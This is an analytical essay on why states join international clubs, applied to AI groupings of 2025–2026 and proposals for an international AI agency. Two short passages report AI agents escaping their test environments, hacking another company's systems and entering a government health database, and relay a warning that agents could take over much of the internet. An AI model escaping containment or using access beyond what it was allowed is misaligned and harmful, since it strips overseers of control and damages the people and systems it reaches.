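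These percentages come from comparing only two explanations, alliances and trade. The method had no formula for spillovers, legitimacy or the need to include every supplier, so it attributed any case they explain to one of those two. Alliances also do not always lead to membership. Turkey joined NATO in 1952 and is allied with most EU members, but it is still outside the EU.

Alliances affected membership more than twice as much in security organizations as in economic ones, and least in environmental ones. This fits the ozone treaty, whose members needed China and India to join whatever their politics, and CoCom, which admitted military allies and left out neutral countries with advanced industries.

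### Rules that leave room for favouritism

Members can favour their friends only if the rules let them. Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club*, argues that accession rules are often vague on purpose. Few organizations check applicants against a fixed standard, and most let existing members vote. GATT was open to any government that controlled its own trade policy, but each applicant had to agree terms with the members, who could ask a lot of one applicant and little of another.

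Davis and Pratt give two reasons why governments want this freedom. Trade makes partners richer, and richer partners can afford stronger armies, so governments prefer to enrich their allies. Governments can also offer membership in return for support on security. The second reason better explains why allies often get in on easy terms, since a government that only wanted its allies to grow rich would hold them to the full rules. Turkey, for example, became a founding member of the OECD in 1961 although it could contribute little to economic coordination.

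The evidence that vague rules permit favouritism is stronger than the evidence that founders intended it. Founders may also write little about entry because they cannot agree or are not yet thinking about newcomers. Davis and Pratt found that alliances had a smaller effect in the roughly one-third of organizations that require a supermajority, unanimity or a committee's approval to admit a state. This result fits the argument poorly, since these rules give members more chances to refuse a rival. It may be because a powerful member finds it harder to bring in a friend when many others can object.

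Favouritism at entry can cause problems later because members seldom leave. States left an organization in only 0.12 per cent of the observations in which they could have, and those with fewer allies among the members were not clearly more likely to leave. An organization that admits a friend may therefore keep it as a member after the friendship ends, as Wassenaar has kept Russia.

### How long countries waited to join GATT

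Many organizations record only when members joined, but GATT's archives also show when each country applied. Davis and Wilf's *Joining the Club* uses these dates to measure how long countries waited before applying and how long their negotiations took. The wait mainly reflects what the applicant wanted, while the length of the negotiations also depends on what the members demanded.

The study covers up to 144 countries between 1948 and 2014. Each additional ally inside the trade regime raised a country's chance of applying in a given year by about 6 per cent. A country that voted with the United States at the UN about as often as Bolivia did was 23 percentage points more likely to apply in its first year of eligibility than one that voted like communist Bulgaria. Neither openness to trade nor the share of a country's trade that went to members consistently predicted when it applied.

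Among the 80 applicants that had to negotiate, democracies and countries that voted with the United States finished sooner. Alliances made no clear difference, probably because many allies did not have to negotiate, having entered as founders or as former colonies of members. South Korea, an American ally, joined in 1967 after only three meetings with the group of members handling its application, and kept much of its protection for industry. Poland applied in 1959, when Washington hoped to loosen Poland's ties to Moscow, and joined in 1967 without giving up its planned economy. Bulgaria, which was closer to the Soviet Union, applied in 1986 and waited four years for the first meeting. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, and the United States blocked the start of membership talks until 2005, when it and European governments offered the talks as an incentive in nuclear negotiations.

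Former colonies help show what applicants wanted, because members could not bargain over their entry. Those more closely aligned with the members still applied sooner, so favouritism by members cannot be the whole explanation. Some governments must have stayed away by choice. Mexico's president broke off nearly completed talks around 1980, partly to show independence from the United States, and Mexico did not join until 1986.

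The weak effect of trade contradicts the domino theory and much of the evidence from North America and EFTA, where governments joined a bloc because exporters were losing ground. Under the theory, each entry makes staying out worse, so countries should have applied faster as the trade regime grew. Davis and Wilf found no clear effect of the share of the world's countries that already belonged. GATT may be a poor test of the theory, since outsiders could get many of its benefits without joining. In 1960, seven years before Poland joined, the United States gave it the same low tariffs as GATT members. Sweden could not get the benefits of the EU's single market so easily from outside.

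### Conflict, democracy and region

Some researchers have studied applicants' own traits rather than their ties to other states. Davis and Wilf cite a 2015 study by Daniela Donno, Shawna Metzger and Bruce Russett, covering 1951 to 2000, which found that members of many organizations keep out conflict-prone states to avoid being drawn into their disputes. NATO, for example, requires applicants to settle their quarrels. BRICS admitted both Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which dispute the ownership of three islands, but its members have no duty to defend one another and so risk little.

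In Davis and Pratt's figures, states that had fought deadly disputes with an organization's members were, if anything, slightly more likely to belong to it. This appears to contradict the screening argument but does not refute it, because neighbouring states both fight more and share more organizations, and the figures include disputes that began after a state had joined.

Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse argued in 2006 that countries becoming democratic are more likely to join international organizations, because membership makes their reforms harder to reverse. Greece, Spain and Portugal wanted to join the European Community partly for this reason. Davis and Wilf found no such effect in the trade regime, where established democracies applied sooner but countries in transition to democracy did not. They cite a 2013 study by Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen that found democratizing states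 tend to create new organizations instead of joining existing ones. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia did both, setting up their own free-trade area in 1992 while working towards EU membership.

Region matters more than alliances or a shared colonial past. *Clubs of Clubs*, a conference paper by Lupu and Greenhill (2011), treats states and organizations as a single network in which each membership is a link. Its grouping procedure starts with every state and organization on its own and keeps merging groups as long as this increases the links within groups relative to those between them. The number of organizations grew from 3 in 1855 to 341 in 1998, but for nearly all of that time the procedure found only two to four groups, which were largely regional. Being in the same region roughly tripled the odds that two states belonged to the same group, while sharing a former colonial ruler doubled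 them and an alliance raised them by about 60 per cent. Davis and Pratt (2019), in *The Forces of Attraction*, an earlier version of their study, cite later work by Greenhill and Lupu, which found that membership has become less regional over time.

### What membership lists leave out

Most states do not belong to most international organizations, and usually nobody has refused them. Clark (1966), in *The Problem of Membership in International Organization*, counted 3,778 memberships in 162 organizations, about a sixth of the total possible if all 141 states and dependencies had joined every one. Sixty organizations had ten members or fewer. Clark attributed much of this to geography and technology, since a fishing commission matters mainly to the countries along its coast.

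A membership list doesn't show whether a state outside the club never wanted to join, wanted to but expected a refusal, or applied and the members rejected it. China, whose application to the missile regime failed in 2004, is missing from that regime's list just like a country that never thought of applying. Good relations with the members might make a state more eager to join or make the members more willing to admit it, and the number of members doesn't show which. GATT's application dates help only in part because, as Davis and Wilf point out, a government that expects hard negotiations may put off applying.

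Researchers have found that states' interests tend to converge after they join the same organizations, so members' similar UN votes may be partly a result of membership. Davis and Pratt tried to limit this problem by comparing membership in each year with alliances in the year before. They also looked at 68 states that gained or lost at least ten allies in a single year, as Turkey did when it gained 13 by joining NATO. In the following five years, these states were more likely to join organizations that included their new allies and less likely to join those that included allies they had lost.

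That is the best evidence that alliances come first, but a common cause could produce the same pattern. A revolution or the collapse of a bloc can lead a government to look for new allies and new economic partners at the same time. Poland joined NATO in 1999 and the EU in 2004, but had wanted to join both since the end of communist rule. NATO membership may have helped it join the EU, but the order of the dates does not prove that.

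If members choose their friends, studies of what clubs achieve have to allow for this, including the one that found extra trade among members of export-control regimes. But members that admit friends with weak records are not simply picking states that would have obeyed the rules anyway, so the organization deserves more of the credit if those states later comply.

### Does enlargement raise a club's legitimacy?

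In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different information, so differences in their answers reflect what they read. In *Making the Club Stronger*, Ferry, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments in Italy, Switzerland and Germany to test whether news of enlargement changes how legitimate people think the EU is.

Croatia joined the EU in 2013. In 2023 it adopted the euro and entered the Schengen area, whose members have removed border checks between them. Some participants read a short text about one of these steps, while a control group read a text about diet. In later surveys, some instead read about Bulgaria's full entry to Schengen in 2025. Some also read about the conditions for joining, or about an outside threat (President Trump's tariffs and doubts about whether the United States is still a reliable partner). All participants then said how far they agreed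 with five statements, such as that the EU is necessary, and the researchers combined the answers into a legitimacy score.

| Survey | People analysed | News of enlargement | What clearly raised the EU's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, December 2023 | 1,104 | Croatia: euro or Schengen | Either item of news |
| Italy, March 2025 | 1,374 | Croatia or Bulgaria: Schengen | Nothing, even with the conditions |
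| Switzerland, August 2025 | 1,119 | Croatia: euro or Schengen | News together with the threat |
| Germany, August 2025 | 3,418 | Croatia or Bulgaria: Schengen | News together with the conditions |

The increase in the first survey was 16 to 18 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move someone in the middle of the range to about the 57th percentile. The German increase was about 4 per cent of the control group's score and was statistically significant only by a looser standard. None of the texts lowered the EU's score, which is the most consistent result. News of Croatia's entry also raised Italians' estimates of how much people respected Croatia by three or four points out of 100. Swiss opinions of Croatia did not change.

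The claim that a threat makes enlargement more popular is less secure. Ferry and colleagues compared each group with the control group. In Switzerland, people who read about both enlargement and the threat gave the EU a higher score than the control group did, while those who read about only one did not clearly differ from it. Comparing people who read both texts with people who read only about the threat would better show what enlargement adds. With fewer than 200 people in each Swiss group, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

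Croatia's entry into the euro and Schengen is also an imperfect guide to admitting an outsider to the EU. Croatia already had a vote, a veto on some questions and a claim on the budget, the main things that worry existing members about a newcomer. One participant objected that "More countries is a problem if they have to vote unanimously", but Croatia already voted on EU laws, and the two steps added only a say in matters reserved for euro or Schengen members, such as interest rates and later entries to Schengen. Others expected little effect because the country was small or had been a member for years. The experiments are better evidence about enlargement in stages, where a state passes one set of tests and then another.

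Ferry and colleagues reply that the EU is a hard test because its rules affect people's daily lives, giving them more reason to object. In the first survey, reading about Croatia also raised support for admitting Bosnia and Herzegovina, the candidate most like it, but hardly changed opinions on Serbia or Turkey. Some Germans read about Sweden's entry to NATO, a true enlargement, though Sweden is about the easiest kind of applicant to welcome. NATO's score rose only slightly, too little to rule out chance, whereas the text about the American threat, which did not mention Sweden, clearly raised it.

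Even if voters think better of a larger club, governments may not enlarge it for that reason. EU governments admitted ten eastern countries even though most had lacked majority support in polls. A small rise in the EU's score when people hear that newcomers met the conditions could help a government defend admitting them, but it cannot explain why the members did so.

### Growing a group in the laboratory

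In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), the economist Roberto Weber used a laboratory game to study whether a group works better if it starts small. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's pay rose with the lowest choice in the group but fell with the player's own choice.

Suppose each player earns 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest choice and pays 10 cents for every unit of their own. If everyone chooses 7, each earns 70 cents, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 10. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 50 cents. Now suppose each of the other players has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7 and otherwise chooses 1. In a pair, choosing 7 then earns 58 cents on average. In a group of twelve, there is only a 31 per cent chance that all eleven others choose 7, so choosing 7 loses 12 cents on average, while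 choosing 1 always earns 10. People can therefore all want the same outcome and still fail to reach it because the group is large.

Groups that began with twelve players soon fell to low effort. Weber also started with pairs, which coordinate easily, and added players gradually. Several of these groups still had high effort when they reached twelve. The method worked when newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, because a player who has watched others repeatedly choose 7, a high effort level, has good reason to choose it too. It failed when newcomers had not seen those results.

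The result supports the advice to start small and grow slowly, but for a different reason than the sequential admission model gives. In that model, states want different rules, and an early start protects the stricter ones. Weber's players all wanted the same thing and needed confidence in one another. Weber also decided when newcomers entered, so the players never had to agree to admit anyone.

The Basel Committee doubled in size within months in 2009, yet it agreed on stricter rules the following year. Its newcomers had known its standards for years, just as the entrants in Weber's experiments had known the earlier rounds, so slow growth may matter less when entrants already know how the group behaves. Slow growth would not have helped Wassenaar with Russia, which has vetoed controls that other members want.

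## AI clubs as they stand in 2026

Governments have formed AI groupings quickly, almost the opposite of the slow growth that worked in Weber's experiments. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the United States and China each launched one, and dozens of states signed up. There are also older, narrower arrangements, and UN bodies in which every member state has a voice.

| Grouping | Started | Who may take part | Participants |
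|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | States that Washington and its partners trust | At least 20 states and the EU by June 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed July 2026 | Any willing government | 38 founding members |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Like-minded governments | Ten at launch |
| US–China arrangement on AI incidents | Autumn 2026 | The two governments | Two |
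| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | 193 states |

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Its founding declaration, signed on 12 December 2025, sets out shared aims and is not a treaty. Taiwan, Canada and the OECD took part in the first meeting as guests. Early in 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counted 11 signatory states. India was not in the first group but joined in February. The EU signed on 25 June, and Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, named 21 members that day. Other counts reached 24.

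The founders gave two kinds of reason for the partnership. According to LatestLY, the State Department said that partners wanted closer ties and feared "coercive dependencies", and that the partnership was "not about isolating others". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the partnership, spoke more bluntly at the Hudson Institute of a race that America must win in technology, customers and supplies, against opponents who use dependency "as a leash". The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) stressed secure supplies and openings for European business, and mentioned neither a race nor opponents.

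Later members may also have signed a milder text. In the version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the second paragraph refers to President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. In the copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government site in September 2026, the second paragraph is about supply chains instead. If the founders dropped the passage to attract newcomers, they acted differently from the Six, who kept their fisheries rule and did not gain Norway as a member.

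A smaller group went further on 15 November, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and protect them together, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). MakhanaMornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration promises no money or access to controlled technology, lists no banned suppliers and does not name China. Working groups are the next step.

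Of the five states that CSIS named as controlling key chokepoints in chipmaking, only Japan and South Korea signed Pax Silica in San Francisco. If Pax Silica were becoming a supplier cartel, its inner group would be expected to include the states that others cannot replace. The EU's signature in June ties the Netherlands and Germany, two of the other three, to the wider partnership, though the Dutch were still resisting American demands over ASML in November.

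Qatar and the Emirates make no chipmaking machines, but they have energy and money to invest, and Qatar is a large producer of the helium that chip factories use. A supply chain defined broadly enough to include these could justify almost any member. Davis's argument that governments choose their friends as members fits the list better, since all nine of America's partners have close security ties with it, though only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have mutual defence treaties with it.

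### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said then that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports 29 signatories, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries.

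Eight more followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). On 9 November Xinhua quoted a Chinese spokesman as saying there were 38 founding members, which matches the original 29 plus these eight and China, if China was not among the 29. The rush at the end of July looks like the result of a deadline for founder status, similar to the one that hurried governments into the AIIB. If so, the unchanged total in November does not show whether interest has faded.

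WAICO's planned work is mostly technical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source software. President Xi Jinping presented the organization as a response to the Global South's call, according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

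The Shanghai-based club's rules on control are much less clear than its invitation to join. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) gives the club's aims and headquarters, but no voting rule, no procedure for later entrants and no number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. A government could infer little from open entry about how much say it would get, since the AIIB also welcomed nearly everyone, yet China kept a veto there. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November.

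No G7 government has signed the WAICO agreement, although four were founders of the AIIB. China needed rich countries as shareholders in the AIIB, but a body for standards and training can start without them. WAICO would need them later for its standards to apply to the American companies that build many of the most advanced models.

### Fifteen AI bodies compared

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI bodies, treaties and declarations. They recorded how each one admits participants and rated its breadth from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (open to all). They also scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it stresses certain principles. A text's "orientation" is the sum of its scores for sovereignty, development and openness, minus its scores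 for rights and safety. For example, a text that scores 1 on development, rights and safety, 0.5 on openness and 0 on sovereignty has an orientation of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

| Body | Entry | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 |
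| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all states | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 |

The bodies that screen entrants by shared values all leaned towards rights and safety. In practice, a values test often means that members decide case by case whom to admit. According to a Council of Europe note on its AI convention, a state outside the Council that did not help draft the treaty can join only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites it.

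Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is designed to fill an empty position, since no existing organization combined universal entry without a values test with a development-first agenda. The position is less empty than they suggest, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and scores on the same side as WAICO. The finding therefore depends on where one sets the cutoff. Guey and colleagues also exclude the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that works on closing the digital divide, because it is a technical body and not a general one for AI. By that standard WAICO might not qualify either, since it works on standards and interoperability.

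WAICO's breadth score is also based on the countries invited to join, not those that joined. Its 38 founders are about a fifth of the UN's members, so a score based on actual membership would be near 0.2, below that of the network of safety institutes.

They predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that its founding terms would impose no political condition, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly rich economies founded in 2020. These predictions can be tested now that countries have signed.

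The first prediction has held, since most of the signatories are African or Asian and none is in the G7. The second seems to have held too, since the signatories include governments as different as those of Brazil, Cuba, Georgia and Iran. But China had already promised in 2025 that membership would be open, so the second prediction amounted to predicting that China would keep its promise.

The third prediction is the most informative because it could easily have failed. The Global Partnership had 44 members after it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. If 38 governments had signed the WAICO agreement at random, eight or nine of them would have come from that group. Brazil and Serbia are the two clear cases of overlap. Still, the first and third predictions are nearly the same, because a body of mostly developing countries will seldom overlap with a body of mostly rich ones.

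Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, which does not fit the picture of two opposed poles. Pax Silica is also missing from the 15 cases. It is the newest American-led club, it admits Qatar and the United Arab Emirates without a democracy test, and its declaration is about prosperity and security. Including it would show the United States moving away from the values-based clubs it helped to found. Guey and colleagues themselves expect WAICO to be "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position to take elsewhere.

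### The network of safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government teams that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched a network of such teams in San Francisco. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

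China is not a member of the network. In February 2025 Chinese universities and research centres presented their own association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network's members have run joint tests to see whether their methods give the same results, and without Chinese testers any common method will carry less weight in China. China's absence has less effect on which models the members can examine. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and the American institute tested DeepSeek's in 2025 without an invitation. Members cannot examine models that Chinese companies keep private, but China's membership alone would not change that, because the network cannot order any company to give access.

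Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the membership than spillovers. Testers handle information about how to get dangerous help out of a model, so the members may fear leaks, as the Five Eyes do. If spillovers had decided who joined, the members should have recruited China early, since a dangerous model can do harm far from where its developer works. Kenya's inclusion suggests that the founders also cared about looking representative.

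### Two governments and 193

Spillovers seem to have brought the United States and China together on one subject, AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the two countries on such incidents and recounts two cases. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

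Downs and his co-authors recommend starting a club with the most willing states. This arrangement instead began with the two states whose developers matter most, and neither is obviously enthusiastic about international rules. An agreement on incidents can benefit both even if each remains free to build what it likes, just as rival armies can benefit from keeping a telephone line open. The agreement is too narrow to show that the two states would accept limits on their models.

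The United States has insisted that cooperation stay small. At the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI, held on 23 September under France's presidency, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position.

In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue among governments. It appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published a preliminary report on AI's benefits and risks in July. Neither body can make binding rules, which may be why both could be open to all countries.

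Interest in AI at the UN has grown much faster than the UN's powers over it. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. In November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, has said that it does not want global governance of AI.

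### How much a year of growth can prove

There is little evidence so far that AI clubs grow because staying outside them is harmful, since outsiders have lost little. The American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 covered Singapore, a Pax Silica member, as well as Indonesia and Brazil, which had signed the WAICO agreement. Joining the American club did not spare Singapore, and we cannot tell whether joining the Chinese one counted against the other two. If Washington reserved its best chips for Pax Silica members, governments outside would have a strong reason to apply, and Kazakhstan might have to choose between the two clubs.

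The legitimacy explanation has better support, at least in the founders' statements. China offers WAICO to states that other AI bodies left out, and many of them signed. But most also trade heavily with China and may have wanted its goodwill, and signing committed them to little. Guey and colleagues call WAICO a case of contested multilateralism, though there was hardly an established AI institution to contest.

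Pax Silica, WAICO and the UN dialogue differ greatly in size, but they can't yet be used to test the breadth-depth trade-off, because all of them demand too little of their members to show whether growth weakens a club.

Early signatures are a poor guide even to a club's eventual size. Founders first sign up the states that were already willing, so the period of fastest growth is the least useful for predicting whether reluctant states will follow. If FATF had kept growing at the pace of its first three years, it would have had about 164 members by 2026, four times its actual number. Observers would have underestimated BRICS, which grew quickly after a long standstill. A signed agreement can also fail to take effect, as the original Trans-Pacific Partnership did. In early November 2026, China was the only one of WAICO's 38 founders known to have ratified.

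## Which explanations fit an international AI agency

In late 2026, no international AI grouping could inspect a developer or stop it from training a model. An AI agency would be an intergovernmental body that set rules for the most advanced systems, or monitored or verified compliance with such rules. Researchers have proposed such agencies for several years, and the heads of leading American AI companies also did so in 2026. These proponents disagree most about which states should found one.

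### Who would join first

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an organization that would check whether governments enforced agreed safety standards on AI developers in their territory, much as FATF evaluates controls on banks, and certify those that did. Certified states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, and might refuse to sell those states specialized chips.

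Haydn Belfield preferred an agency that inspects facilities, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described five stages. National safety institutes would test new models, then pool their data and methods. Governments would turn the methods into common standards at AI summits. The new agency would then check whether companies keep their published commitments, and finally its auditors would visit the largest data centres. Belfield expected the founders to be American allies. He thought China would probably stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and the allies' fear of Chinese spying. Members would sell advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards.

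The AI summits have not settled who should take part. Britain invited 28 participants, including China, to the first one in 2023, and France expected more than 90 countries in Paris in February 2025. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to choose: the host decides, members must meet fixed criteria, a core group meets with the host's guests, or everyone may come. It recommends a core group for advanced AI and a wider second track on AI's public benefits. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. A new American administration had just taken office, so their refusal may have had little to do with the larger guest list.

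Company leaders published their own plans in 2026. In May, OpenAI backed a global body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum that would offer AI technology to nations and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The rules would bind both men's companies, so both have an interest in who writes them.

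| Proposal | Founders | China's place | How other states enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and co-authors, 2023 | States that win certification | Could qualify | By meeting the standards, or they lose trade |
| Belfield, 2024 | American allies | Probably outside | By meeting the standards, in return for chips |
| Velasco and colleagues, 2025 | 15 countries and the EU | In the core group | By meeting criteria that the core group reviews |
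| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Joint leader | By letting the coalition track their AI chips |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The United States leads | Member | By following the rules, in return for technology |
| Amodei, 2026 | Democracies and their companies | Partner in later talks | Not specified |

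### What a state would lose by staying out

Gruber's mechanism, in which a club makes outsiders worse off, requires something that members can withhold, and advanced chips fit well. Belfield notes that each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so an excluded state can't rely on a stockpile for long.

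Governments can withhold models too. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew its two most advanced models because a US Commerce Department order restricted foreign access. But the United States acted alone and gave no exemption to governments that followed safety rules. Access would give states a reason to join an agency only if Washington agreed to make it depend on following the agency's rules.

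Downloadable models weaken the pressure to join. Suppose the best models are worth 100 a year to a country, a free downloadable model is worth 80, and obeying the agency reduces the value of membership by 15. The country joins, because membership leaves it with 85. If the free model improves until it is worth 90, the country does better outside. Withholding chips as well as the best models restores the pressure, because a country needs computers to run a free model. If its existing computers let it get only 40 from the free model, it does better to join.

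Chips can also be a poor incentive for China, the state that matters most. A reward works only if it depends on what the other side does. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his third step was to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. On those terms China would cooperate and still get no chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual deal. Amodei's side can answer that chips are the main source of the American lead, and that the United States shouldn't give up that lead for a promise from Beijing until someone can verify the promise.

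The supplier-coverage explanation implies different club sizes for chips and models. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together control most of the supply of advanced chips. (Velasco and colleagues left Taiwan out of their core group, though its factories make most of these chips.) A rule against publishing dangerous models needs many more members, because once any developer publishes a model, people can copy it indefinitely. A single state that allows publication can therefore defeat the rule for everyone.

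### Harm that crosses borders

Spillovers are the best reason for governments to want an agency. *The Closing Window* (2026) starts from the premise that catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten every country, wherever it was built. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked another company's systems. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

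So far, though, the harm has come from the companies of the leading state. Members of the ozone treaty had to persuade outsiders to stop making CFCs, whereas an AI agency would have to begin with its most powerful founder. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that Amodei and his counterpart at Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but said they could not slow down alone. Governments face the same problem with one another. *The Closing Window* expects states to accept long restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same.

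That confidence is hard to get. Scientists found illegal CFC production by sampling air, but nobody can detect a training run that way. Inspectors would have to enter data centres, some of them military. Rivals sometimes accept such inspections. The American and Soviet governments let each other inspect their missile bases under the START treaties, after decades of fearing nuclear war. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that states accepted expensive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they were convinced of the danger.

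### Early rules, excluded states and rising powers

Some Americans want to set the rules while their country leads. Anthropic argues in a paper on the United States and China in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and can shape the rules for AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that American state and federal rules were laying the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. The Six similarly agreed on fisheries before Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway could take part.

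AI rules may not last as long as fishing rights. Several governments apply extra checks to models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and they expect to raise that number as computers improve. Each revision gives newcomers a chance to change the threshold. Testing methods are more likely to last, because companies and regulators build their procedures around them. Unlike Ireland, latecomers would also have an alternative in China, which has its own models, a large market and a rival organization in Shanghai.

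The IAEA is evidence that an agency can admit many members before it agrees on strict rules, although the theory of sequential admission advises the keenest states to finish those rules first. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it agreed on the model for full inspections about 13 years after its founding, when it had roughly a hundred members. But these states shared a fear of more countries getting the bomb, and a separate treaty obliged non-nuclear states to accept inspection.

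Excluded governments are already demanding a say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua reported. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026), the Brazilian official James Görgen warned that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would serve their members and leave everyone else with the consequences. These complaints have more force than complaints about the Security Council, because a dissatisfied state can join the Shanghai organization instead. But most of the complaining states have no leading developer, so an agency could do much of its early work without them. Legitimacy would matter more when the agency needed to enter data centres that American companies had built abroad, for example in the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

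China's claim rests on power as well as fairness. China fits Kruck and Zangl's description of a state worth co-opting, since it could wreck a safety agreement alone and its government says it wants safety cooperation. OpenAI's May plan, which proposed membership for China under American leadership, was almost a textbook offer of co-optation. Whether China takes such an offer depends partly on how each side expects the gap between them to change. If China expects to catch up, it gains by waiting for better terms, while the Americans gain by settling now. If AI systems that help to build their successors widen the American lead, as Amodei thinks they might, the incentives reverse.

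### How the spread of capability changes the pressure

The number of states an agency needs depends on how fast dangerous abilities spread and how fast others learn to defend against them. In an invented example, a model crosses the danger threshold when it can shut down a country's hospitals. The leading state's developers build such a model in month 0, the second state's developers build one in month 8, and someone publishes a downloadable one in month 12, which 60 states have enough computers to run.

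If hospitals never learn to defend themselves, the danger threshold stays fixed and more and more states matter. If defenders instead need ten months to make each new ability harmless, the threshold rises with the frontier and only two states ever matter. The second state gets each ability after eight months, two months before the defences are ready. Everyone else can download it after twelve months, when it has already been harmless for two.

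| Month | States with a dangerous model, fixed threshold | States with a dangerous model, defences after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 24 | 60 | 2 |

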